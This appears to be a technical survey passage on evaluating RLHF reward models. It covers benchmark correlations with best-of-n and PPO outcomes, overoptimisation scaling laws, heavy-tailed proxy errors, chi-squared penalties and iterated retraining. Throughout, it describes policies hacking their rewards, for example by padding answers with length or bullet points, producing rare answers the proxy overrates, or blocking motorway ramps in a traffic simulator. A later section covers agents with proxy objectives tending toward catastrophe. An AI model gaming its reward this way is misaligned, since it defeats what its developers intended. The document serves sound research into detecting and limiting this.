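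Testing a reward model on prompts like those the policy will face helped predict the outcome of best-of-n, but was less reliable for PPO. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. After PPO, the correlation between accuracy and outcome on maths prompts was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted the outcome on simple chat prompts better than accuracy on those chat prompts did (0.61 against 0.35). Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, but PPO changes one policy for all of them, so a reward model's mistakes on one kind of prompt can affect the answers to another.

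Testing reward models on answers from the model that will be trained, instead of RewardBench's own answers from various models, raised accuracy's correlation with PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered its correlation with best-of-n results from 0.75 to 0.64. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow the preferences of individual users, reports a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have.

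Accuracy predicts the outcome slightly better when the test has more answers per prompt. With two answers per prompt, its Spearman correlation with the outcome was 0.64 for both best-of-n and PPO. With five answers, which make ten pairs, the correlation rose to 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. But people have to make more comparisons to sort five answers than two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons, which were simulated and error-prone, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

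### The correlation depends on the collection

The highest published correlation comes from RewardBench 2, a newer and larger study by Malik and colleagues. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model has already seen them. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87. They took the answers from a fairly weak model because stronger models got so many right that it mattered less which one the reward model picked. A better reward model should therefore make less difference to a developer with a strong model.

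They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Before training, this policy averaged 54.1 on their test tasks. The results fall into four groups. (The best-of-16 results use a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the PPO results.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
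|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, decent | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, but trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

"Lineage" here means the series of models that a reward model was trained from. The first group's reward models started from Tulu models, as did the policy, and the third group's started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both families descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

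The nine decent reward models from the policy's own lineage all gave nearly the same result, although their benchmark scores differ by 19 points. The best result, 60.7, came from the second-lowest scorer among them. The most accurate of the 17 reward models scored 72.9 and gave the best result with best-of-16, but with PPO it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Other benchmarks have the same problem. The original RewardBench, for instance, also gives its three highest scores to the three reward models from a different lineage.

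The published results can therefore support almost any correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, depending on which runs one includes.

| Runs included | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the single worst reward model | 0.21 |
| The 14 with a benchmark score above 45 | −0.72 |
| The 12 with matching lineage and prompts | 0.88 |
| The nine decent ones among those 12 | −0.26 |

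Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on flipped labels. As a result, the worst model scores 6.1, far below the 25 that guessing would earn on most of the benchmark. Nobody would consider using this model, yet it accounts for most of the correlation across all 17. A high correlation across models that range from terrible to excellent does little to help a developer choose between two good ones.

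The flat results among decent reward models may also reflect how the runs were reported. For each run, Malik and colleagues report the best version of the policy saved during training, which would hide any damage a less accurate reward model did late in training.

It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour answers from their own model family more than other reward models do. This can't be the whole explanation, because a bonus that goes equally to all of a policy's answers cancels out in training. Another possibility is reward variance, which depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than use the reward model itself.

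### Ranking answers and ranking chatbots

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge policies trained using nine public reward models. Each policy started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model ranked the answers to each prompt. Its top-ranked answer became the "chosen" answer, and one from a random place in its ranking became the "rejected" answer. The team then trained the policies directly on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't score any new answers during training.

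The nine trained models were tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on these models and three untrained ones.

To see which test would have predicted the outcome, they gave the reward models 16,038 earlier pairs from the same website, with answers by 20 well-known chatbots. They measured pairwise accuracy, or how often each reward model agreed with the human votes. They also combined each reward model's choices into a ranking of the 20 chatbots and compared it with the ranking from human votes. These tests and others on questions with checkable answers make up their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

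| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation on 20 chatbots | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
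| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The Pearson correlation between pairwise accuracy and Arena score was 0.71. It rose to about 0.8 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by one of its weakest categories of prompt rather than its average, perhaps because training exploits weaknesses in the reward model. Agreement on the order of the chatbots had almost no correlation with Arena score. The correlation was −0.05 for the Spearman figures in the table, and Kendall's tau did no better.

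Both measures test ranking agreement, but one ranks chatbots and the other ranks pairs of answers. A reward model that scored answers only by which chatbot wrote them, with stronger chatbots scoring higher, would rank the 20 chatbots perfectly. It would often be wrong on single pairs, because weaker chatbots sometimes give the better answer. It would also be useless for choosing between 16 answers from the same model, which is what the training required. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B comes closest to this pattern, with the best chatbot ranking of the nine, the worst pairwise accuracy and one of the lowest Arena scores.

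Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 of the pairs, so when the choices are added up to rank the chatbots, a reward model's random mistakes largely cancel out, while a consistent bias builds up. Frick and colleagues included a simple rule that prefers longer answers. Its pairwise accuracy was 59.8 percent, higher than that of three of the nine reward models, but its ranking of the chatbots had a Spearman correlation of only 0.34 because it consistently favours the wordy ones. DPO learns from individual pairs, so random mistakes in those pairs do affect the policy.

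Nine reward models are too few to settle the question. With nine data points, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.29 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.8 and about −0.66 to 0.66 for a correlation of 0, so the two overlap widely. The 0.8 is also the highest of dozens of combinations of measures and categories, so some of it is probably luck. Without the two Athene models, the correlation between pairwise accuracy and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. The trained models were also close in quality, and people would prefer the best of them to the worst only about 56 percent of the time.

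This experiment also could not test whether score accuracy matters, because DPO used only a reward model's ranking of the 16 answers. Frick and colleagues note that methods such as PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

Among these nine, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with a lower Arena score. The team had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so this doesn't show that the benchmark was worthless. The same thing happens among the 14 better reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

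### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, that moderately accurate reward models lead to better language models than highly accurate ones do. They trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The team varied their accuracy by training some for only a few steps and others for thousands. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model somewhere in the middle of the accuracy range.

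The main weakness is how success was measured. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with three other reward models, which were 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent accurate. Each was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model used for training on the same task. A low score for a policy trained with the most accurate reward model may therefore come from the scoring model's errors.

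Chance could also produce this result. The paper lists a single random seed and shows the outcomes as surfaces without error bars. If accuracy made no difference and the team compared, say, ten reward models in one noisy run each, the model that produced the best policy would be neither the most nor the least accurate 80 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues also use "accuracy" to mean binary classification accuracy, such as how often a reward model correctly labels a passage as relevant or irrelevant, rather than pairwise accuracy. A reward model can be good at this and still be poor at telling which of two relevant passages is better. Longer training may also have changed more than accuracy. In two of the three tasks, the best reward model gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, which would fit the theory about reward variance.

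Malik and colleagues' results give the claim little support. Among their nine decent reward models of the right lineage, the two most accurate produced policies that scored 59.8 and 60.4, in the middle of a very narrow range. Higher accuracy brought no benefit there and did no clear harm. Across their 14 better reward models, accuracy has a strong negative correlation with policy score, but only because most of the models with the highest accuracy have the wrong lineage. Someone who didn't know about the lineages could easily have mistaken this for an accuracy paradox.

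### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Newer reward models are often *generative*, meaning they are language models that write an assessment of two answers and then name the better one. Developers also test these models by pairwise accuracy, but a 2026 study found that pairwise accuracy can miss a large difference between them.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the average on those tests collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B.

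There was no warning of this in pairwise accuracy, but there was in the judges' written reasons. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a judge compares two answers to somebody who froze during a presentation, one sympathetic and one cold and clinical. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the answer has bullet points. The team counted how often a correct verdict came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation.

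| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A judge that scores answers higher for having bullet points will do well on a benchmark where the better answers happen to have more of them. In training, however, the policy can add bullet points to every answer, and they then stop being a sign of quality. Training a judge only to give the right verdict can make it rely more on such flawed signals. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Rewarding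 sound reasons as well lowered that share to 29.2 percent and led to better policies.

The comparison of policies uses only two judges, though, and they differ in more than their reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. Unsurprisingly, its own judgements came out best, with at most 5.6 percent unsound. Lai and colleagues did check its decisions against those of human annotators.

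Ordinary reward models have the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes. A higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot quality. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but its answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

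In robotics, *Event2Reward* (2026) reports a model that could tell successful attempts at a task from failed ones with 98.3 percent accuracy, averaged over four tasks. Yet a robot trained with it scored only 19.4 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for one trained with an alternative. The rewards in training came from the model's estimates of progress at each moment. The accuracy test covered only its comparisons of whole attempts, so those estimates may have been inaccurate despite the high test score.

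Training with an automatic checker, as developers do for maths and code, can also go wrong even when the checker ranks outputs perfectly, as happened with the partial-credit reward in Shang and colleagues' experiment.

### Do the scores predict any better?

Pairwise accuracy ignores the gaps between scores. If that is why it is a limited guide to RLHF, a measure that includes the gaps should do better. Wen and colleagues tried several such measures, using five answers per prompt. One of these, "best of five", is the share of the possible gain that a reward model achieves by picking one of the five answers.

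| Measure | Uses the size of the scores? | Spearman correlation with outcome, best-of-n | Spearman correlation with outcome, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | no | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | no | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Spearman correlation | no | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Pearson correlation | yes | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Best of five | yes, the true ones | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | yes | 0.17 | 0.06 |

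The first five are practically tied, since each of these correlations varied by 0.01 to 0.02 when the team drew different test answers. The Pearson correlation was unlikely to do better here because all ten reward models started from the same model and learned from the same prompts and answers, so their gaps were probably distorted in similar ways. An experiment like the one by Razin and colleagues, which shrank the gaps on half the prompts, would be a harder test for pairwise accuracy.

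*Calibration error* did far worse than the rest. A reward model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from its gaps, for instance on 73 percent of pairs with a gap of 1. To measure this, Wen and colleagues sorted the pairs into groups by the size of the gap and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{predicted accuracy}_m\big|,$$

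where $n_m$ is the number of pairs in group $m$ and $n$ is the total.

Calibration is a kind of score accuracy that doesn't need a zero point, so it suits reward models better than plain score error. But a perfectly calibrated reward model can be useless for training a policy, because its confidence can be justified even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. For example, if it gives almost the same score to every answer and orders half the pairs correctly, it predicts 50 percent accuracy and achieves it. A reward model trained on many flipped labels will tend towards this, because the flipped labels push its predicted probabilities towards 50 percent.

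*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and found that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate, although the relationship is far from perfect.

PPE includes one measure that depends partly on the gaps between scores and did predict well. For questions with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 within each prompt and measured how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones. On every set of questions, this measure predicted the Arena scores better than their other measures based on correctness. But it used all 32 answers to each prompt, while pairwise accuracy used only five pairs, so the extra data may explain the advantage.

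The 102 RewardBench 2 questions with several right answers, called Ties, test score gaps most directly, because a reward model does better on them when its scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Suppose a reward model scores red 6, blue 4 and brown 3 as colours of the rainbow. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but the gap between blue and brown is only 1, while the gap between red and blue is 2. In RLHF, it would push the policy towards always saying red more strongly than from brown to blue. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change the result, so the test measures the relative sizes of the gaps, which also determine how a reward ranks policies.

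Ties scores correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores on most other parts of the benchmark did. Malik and colleagues point out that none of their tasks requires the skill Ties tests. Best-of-n is also the wrong test of that skill's benefit, because it uses only the order of the scores.

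## Does agreement last once the proxy is optimised?

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers collected before training. Best-of-n and RLHF then favour answers that the proxy scores highly, some of which score highly only because the proxy overrates them. A proxy can therefore agree closely with the true scores on the test answers but poorly on the answers that users see.

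### One bad answer in 200

Suppose a language model's answers to a prompt have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a proxy scores every answer exactly right except one, which the model gives once in every 200 tries. That answer's true score is 0, but the proxy gives it 101. About 1 percent of random pairs contain this answer and a different one, and the proxy misranks only those pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is about 99 percent. Its scores are also accurate, with a mean absolute error of about half a point.

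Best-of-n picks the bad answer whenever it turns up among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.995^n$.

| n | Chance of picking the bad answer | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 94.6 | 86.9 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 99.2 | 71.4 |
| 256 | 72.3% | 100.6 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 101.0 | 0.7 |

The average true score peaks at 87 when $n$ is 14 and then falls sharply, while the average proxy score keeps rising. This is *overoptimisation*, which means pushing a proxy so far that the true score levels off or falls. The candidates change while the proxy stays the same. On pairs of answers that best-of-64 had picked, the proxy would get about 40 percent wrong.

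### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen this happen, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the true scores. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the larger model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy score and the true score.

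They measured how far the policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n they used $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true score followed

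$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy and method, and a larger $\beta$ makes the gain disappear sooner. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. Penalising movement away from the starting policy had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

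Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and limits the KL divergence to $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers, so it can't help a policy do better than picking the best of those that suit the prompt. If true scores follow a normal distribution, the best of $N$ answers is on average about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Doubling that gain means raising $N$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand relevant answers to a trillion. The KL limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and a developer who exceeds that limit risks optimising the proxy's errors.

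In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They also note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall with methods that don't train a separate reward model.

### What accuracy would mean if errors were normal

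Some loss is unavoidable even with well-behaved errors. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

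If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a proxy gain of 10 is worth 5. Wen and colleagues connected this share to pairwise accuracy by working out how often the noise reverses a random pair. They solved their equation numerically, but a standard result about normal distributions gives the answer directly. For a pairwise accuracy of $a$,

$$\text{share} = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

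| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

If real errors were independent noise like this, pairwise accuracy would be all a developer needed to know, and more optimisation would never lower the true score. But in the earlier example, optimising a proxy with 99 percent accuracy loses nearly all of the true score at $n = 1{,}000$. The error in that example isn't independent noise, because the proxy's only mistake is to overrate a worthless answer.

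The measured curves also fall, so normal noise can't be the only cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. In such answers, a feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality.

Wen and colleagues compared the formula with best-of-n results from their ten reward models and found clear outliers. Optimising the other models rarely lowered the true score when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the truth. When the truth was instead a model trained with 15 percent of its labels flipped, the true score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Pairs of proxy and truth with similar accuracy gave quite different results, so accuracy alone couldn't predict the fall.

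### Rare but enormous errors

Errors do more harm if they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely with such errors. A policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and gaining almost no true reward.

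A policy can raise its average proxy score with little KL divergence by very rarely giving answers that the proxy hugely overrates. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$. If the policy gives answers overrated by more than 1,000 points 1 percent of the time, its average proxy score rises by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Giving answers overrated by more than 100,000 points once in 10,000 tries produces the same gain with a divergence of about 0.001. Almost all answers are as before, so the average true score barely moves. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, either method would require a KL divergence of about 10.

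Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the answers whose proxy score is above some threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than the true scores, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true score back to what it was with no threshold, because almost every answer that passes does so because of a huge error. If the errors have light enough tails and true scores have no upper limit, the average true score keeps rising.

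Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases because it ignores how large the errors are, and a test set of ordinary size will rarely contain the worst ones.

The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, and the rewards looked light-tailed on nearly every check. When they searched for high-scoring strings, they found only modest rewards, on strings so improbable that using them 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13. But light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are also independent of quality, and the team doubts that they are in practice. In the earlier example, the bad answer causes a collapse even though no error is larger than 101 points.

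### Correlation under a base policy

Skalse and colleagues' *unhackable* proxy is safe to optimise but must match the true reward in everything except its unit and zero point. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the weaker and more realistic assumption that the proxy has a positive Pearson correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as the policy before training. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

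One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But the policy that maximises average speed blocks the motorway's entrance ramps with parked cars. Traffic on the motorway speeds up, while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

Write $J$ and $\tilde J$ for a policy's average true and proxy reward, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy $\pi_0$. For a single prompt, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

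$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1.$$

The true gain is at least the proxy gain minus a deduction that grows as the correlation weakens and as the policy moves away from the base policy. The proxy with one bad answer in 200 has a correlation of 0.97. For best-of-16, this bound guarantees a true gain of at least 26 points, and the actual gain is 37. For best-of-1,000, it allows a loss of up to 50 points, and the actual loss is 49.

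Developers can't maximise the true reward directly, but they can maximise this lower bound, which amounts to maximising

$$\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The usual RLHF penalty uses the KL divergence instead, which depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become. The $\chi^2$ divergence depends on that number itself, so it penalises a policy much more for making rare answers common. In the heavy-tailed example, making one-in-a-million answers appear 1 percent of the time gave a KL divergence of 0.08, while the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100.

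Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings, and training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five. In their RLHF experiment, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training with no penalty. It rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and to 16.94 with the best $\chi^2$ penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small, given that the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs. In tasks with many steps, it mattered more whether the penalty covered the situations the policy reached as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, for example, penalising only the actions gave no improvement on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses led over time to dangerous glucose levels.

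The method depends on a good estimate of $\rho$. A test on 100 ordinary answers would miss the one-in-200 answer 61 percent of the time. The proxy would then appear perfectly correlated with the truth, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

### Low error doesn't guarantee low regret

Judging proxies by score accuracy doesn't avoid this problem, because an average error that is low before optimisation can be high afterwards. It can grow by as much as the largest factor by which optimisation makes any answer likelier, which for best-of-n is at most $n$. An average error of half a point could therefore become about 8 points with best-of-16, and in the one-in-200 example it becomes 7.8. RLHF has no such cap, since enough training can turn an answer that the starting policy gives once in a billion tries into the usual one.

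Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an *error-regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed level of average error, regret can still be high under some realistic data distributions, and similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The error has to be low relative to the probability of the rarest answer that optimisation might find, and for long texts that probability is tiny.

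More data of the same kind may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so fitting it means choosing which answers to score accurately. Unlimited comparisons between the starting policy's answers would produce the best fit to those answers, which is generally a different reward model from the best fit to the trained policy's answers.

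Score accuracy and ranking agreement can therefore both mislead when they are averaged over candidates unlike those the optimised proxy has to judge. The proxy in the example had a pairwise accuracy of 99 percent and an average error of half a point, but neither figure was relevant under best-of-1,000. A guarantee that covers every answer would still hold. If no score is off by more than $e$, the answer with the highest proxy score is at most $2e$ worse than the best one available, and if every pair is in the right order, best-of-n loses nothing. But a test on a sample of answers can't provide such a guarantee.

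### Testing again on fresh answers

Developers can, though, sample new answers from the policy as it changes, have people judge them, and retest or retrain the proxy. Optimisation also makes the proxy's errors easier to find. Ten answers from the starting policy would include the one-in-200 answer 5 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for ten answers picked by best-of-64.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much retraining the reward model would help. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, training a new reward model before each one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final true score is $\beta d \ln k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four only $0.29\,\beta d$. Retraining would not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

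Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model, using a larger reward model's score as the true score. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same distance, even when each reward model was trained only on the latest round's comparisons and so had no more data than the first. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. The gains flattened after about three rounds, much as the formula suggests, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safest, because policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover.

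Some methods try to get the same benefit without new human labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy had become more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, their method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 63 to 74 percent. However, in a breakdown based on single runs, about two thirds of the improvement came from a separate change, penalising distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports higher true reward after continually adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers.

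Training against a proxy can still go wrong when the proxy judges fresh answers but gets no fresh labels. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used each judge to choose between pairs of new stories from the policy in training. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge led to a better policy at its peak. With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had not been trained. The judges compared fresh stories at every step, but nobody checked or corrected their verdicts on those stories.

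This comparison may favour the verdict-only judges, because the model that supplied the true ratings was also a verdict-only judge, from the same family and trained the same way. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, the results were inconclusive.

The timing of the fresh answers also matters. Wen and colleagues tested reward models on the policy's own answers, with mixed results, but those answers came from the policy before optimisation. Using the training prompts seems to help more. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on those prompts predicted the results of training much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Neither test can show in advance how the reward model will score answers that the policy doesn't yet give.

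Testing again also assumes that mistakes do little harm. A developer can throw away a bad story, but can't undo a bad decision by an agent that runs a power grid. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that optimise a fixed proxy for the outcomes of their actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One condition is that the vast majority of possible outcomes are much worse than the present. In their model, an agent that acts at random is safe, and one with suitably limited abilities is both safe and useful. Retesting would give people a chance to correct the proxy only if they could judge the agent's plans before it carried them out.

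## Do model rankings carry over from one benchmark to another?

After developers have spent years keeping the designs that score well on a popular test, a high score might only show that a model suits that test. This largely didn't happen in image classification, where models kept nearly the same order on new images even though researchers had competed over the same test images for about a decade. Rankings of language models carry over less reliably, partly because models differ in how much they have been trained for each test.

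### New images, nearly the same order

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

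| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

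The models in the table lost between 10 and 13 points, but their order hardly changed. The largest changes in rank were among the top models, whose original scores were less than half a point apart.

On CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points. The weaker models generally lost more, which widened the gaps between models without reversing many of them. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the results well on both datasets:

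$$\text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2, \qquad \text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7.$$

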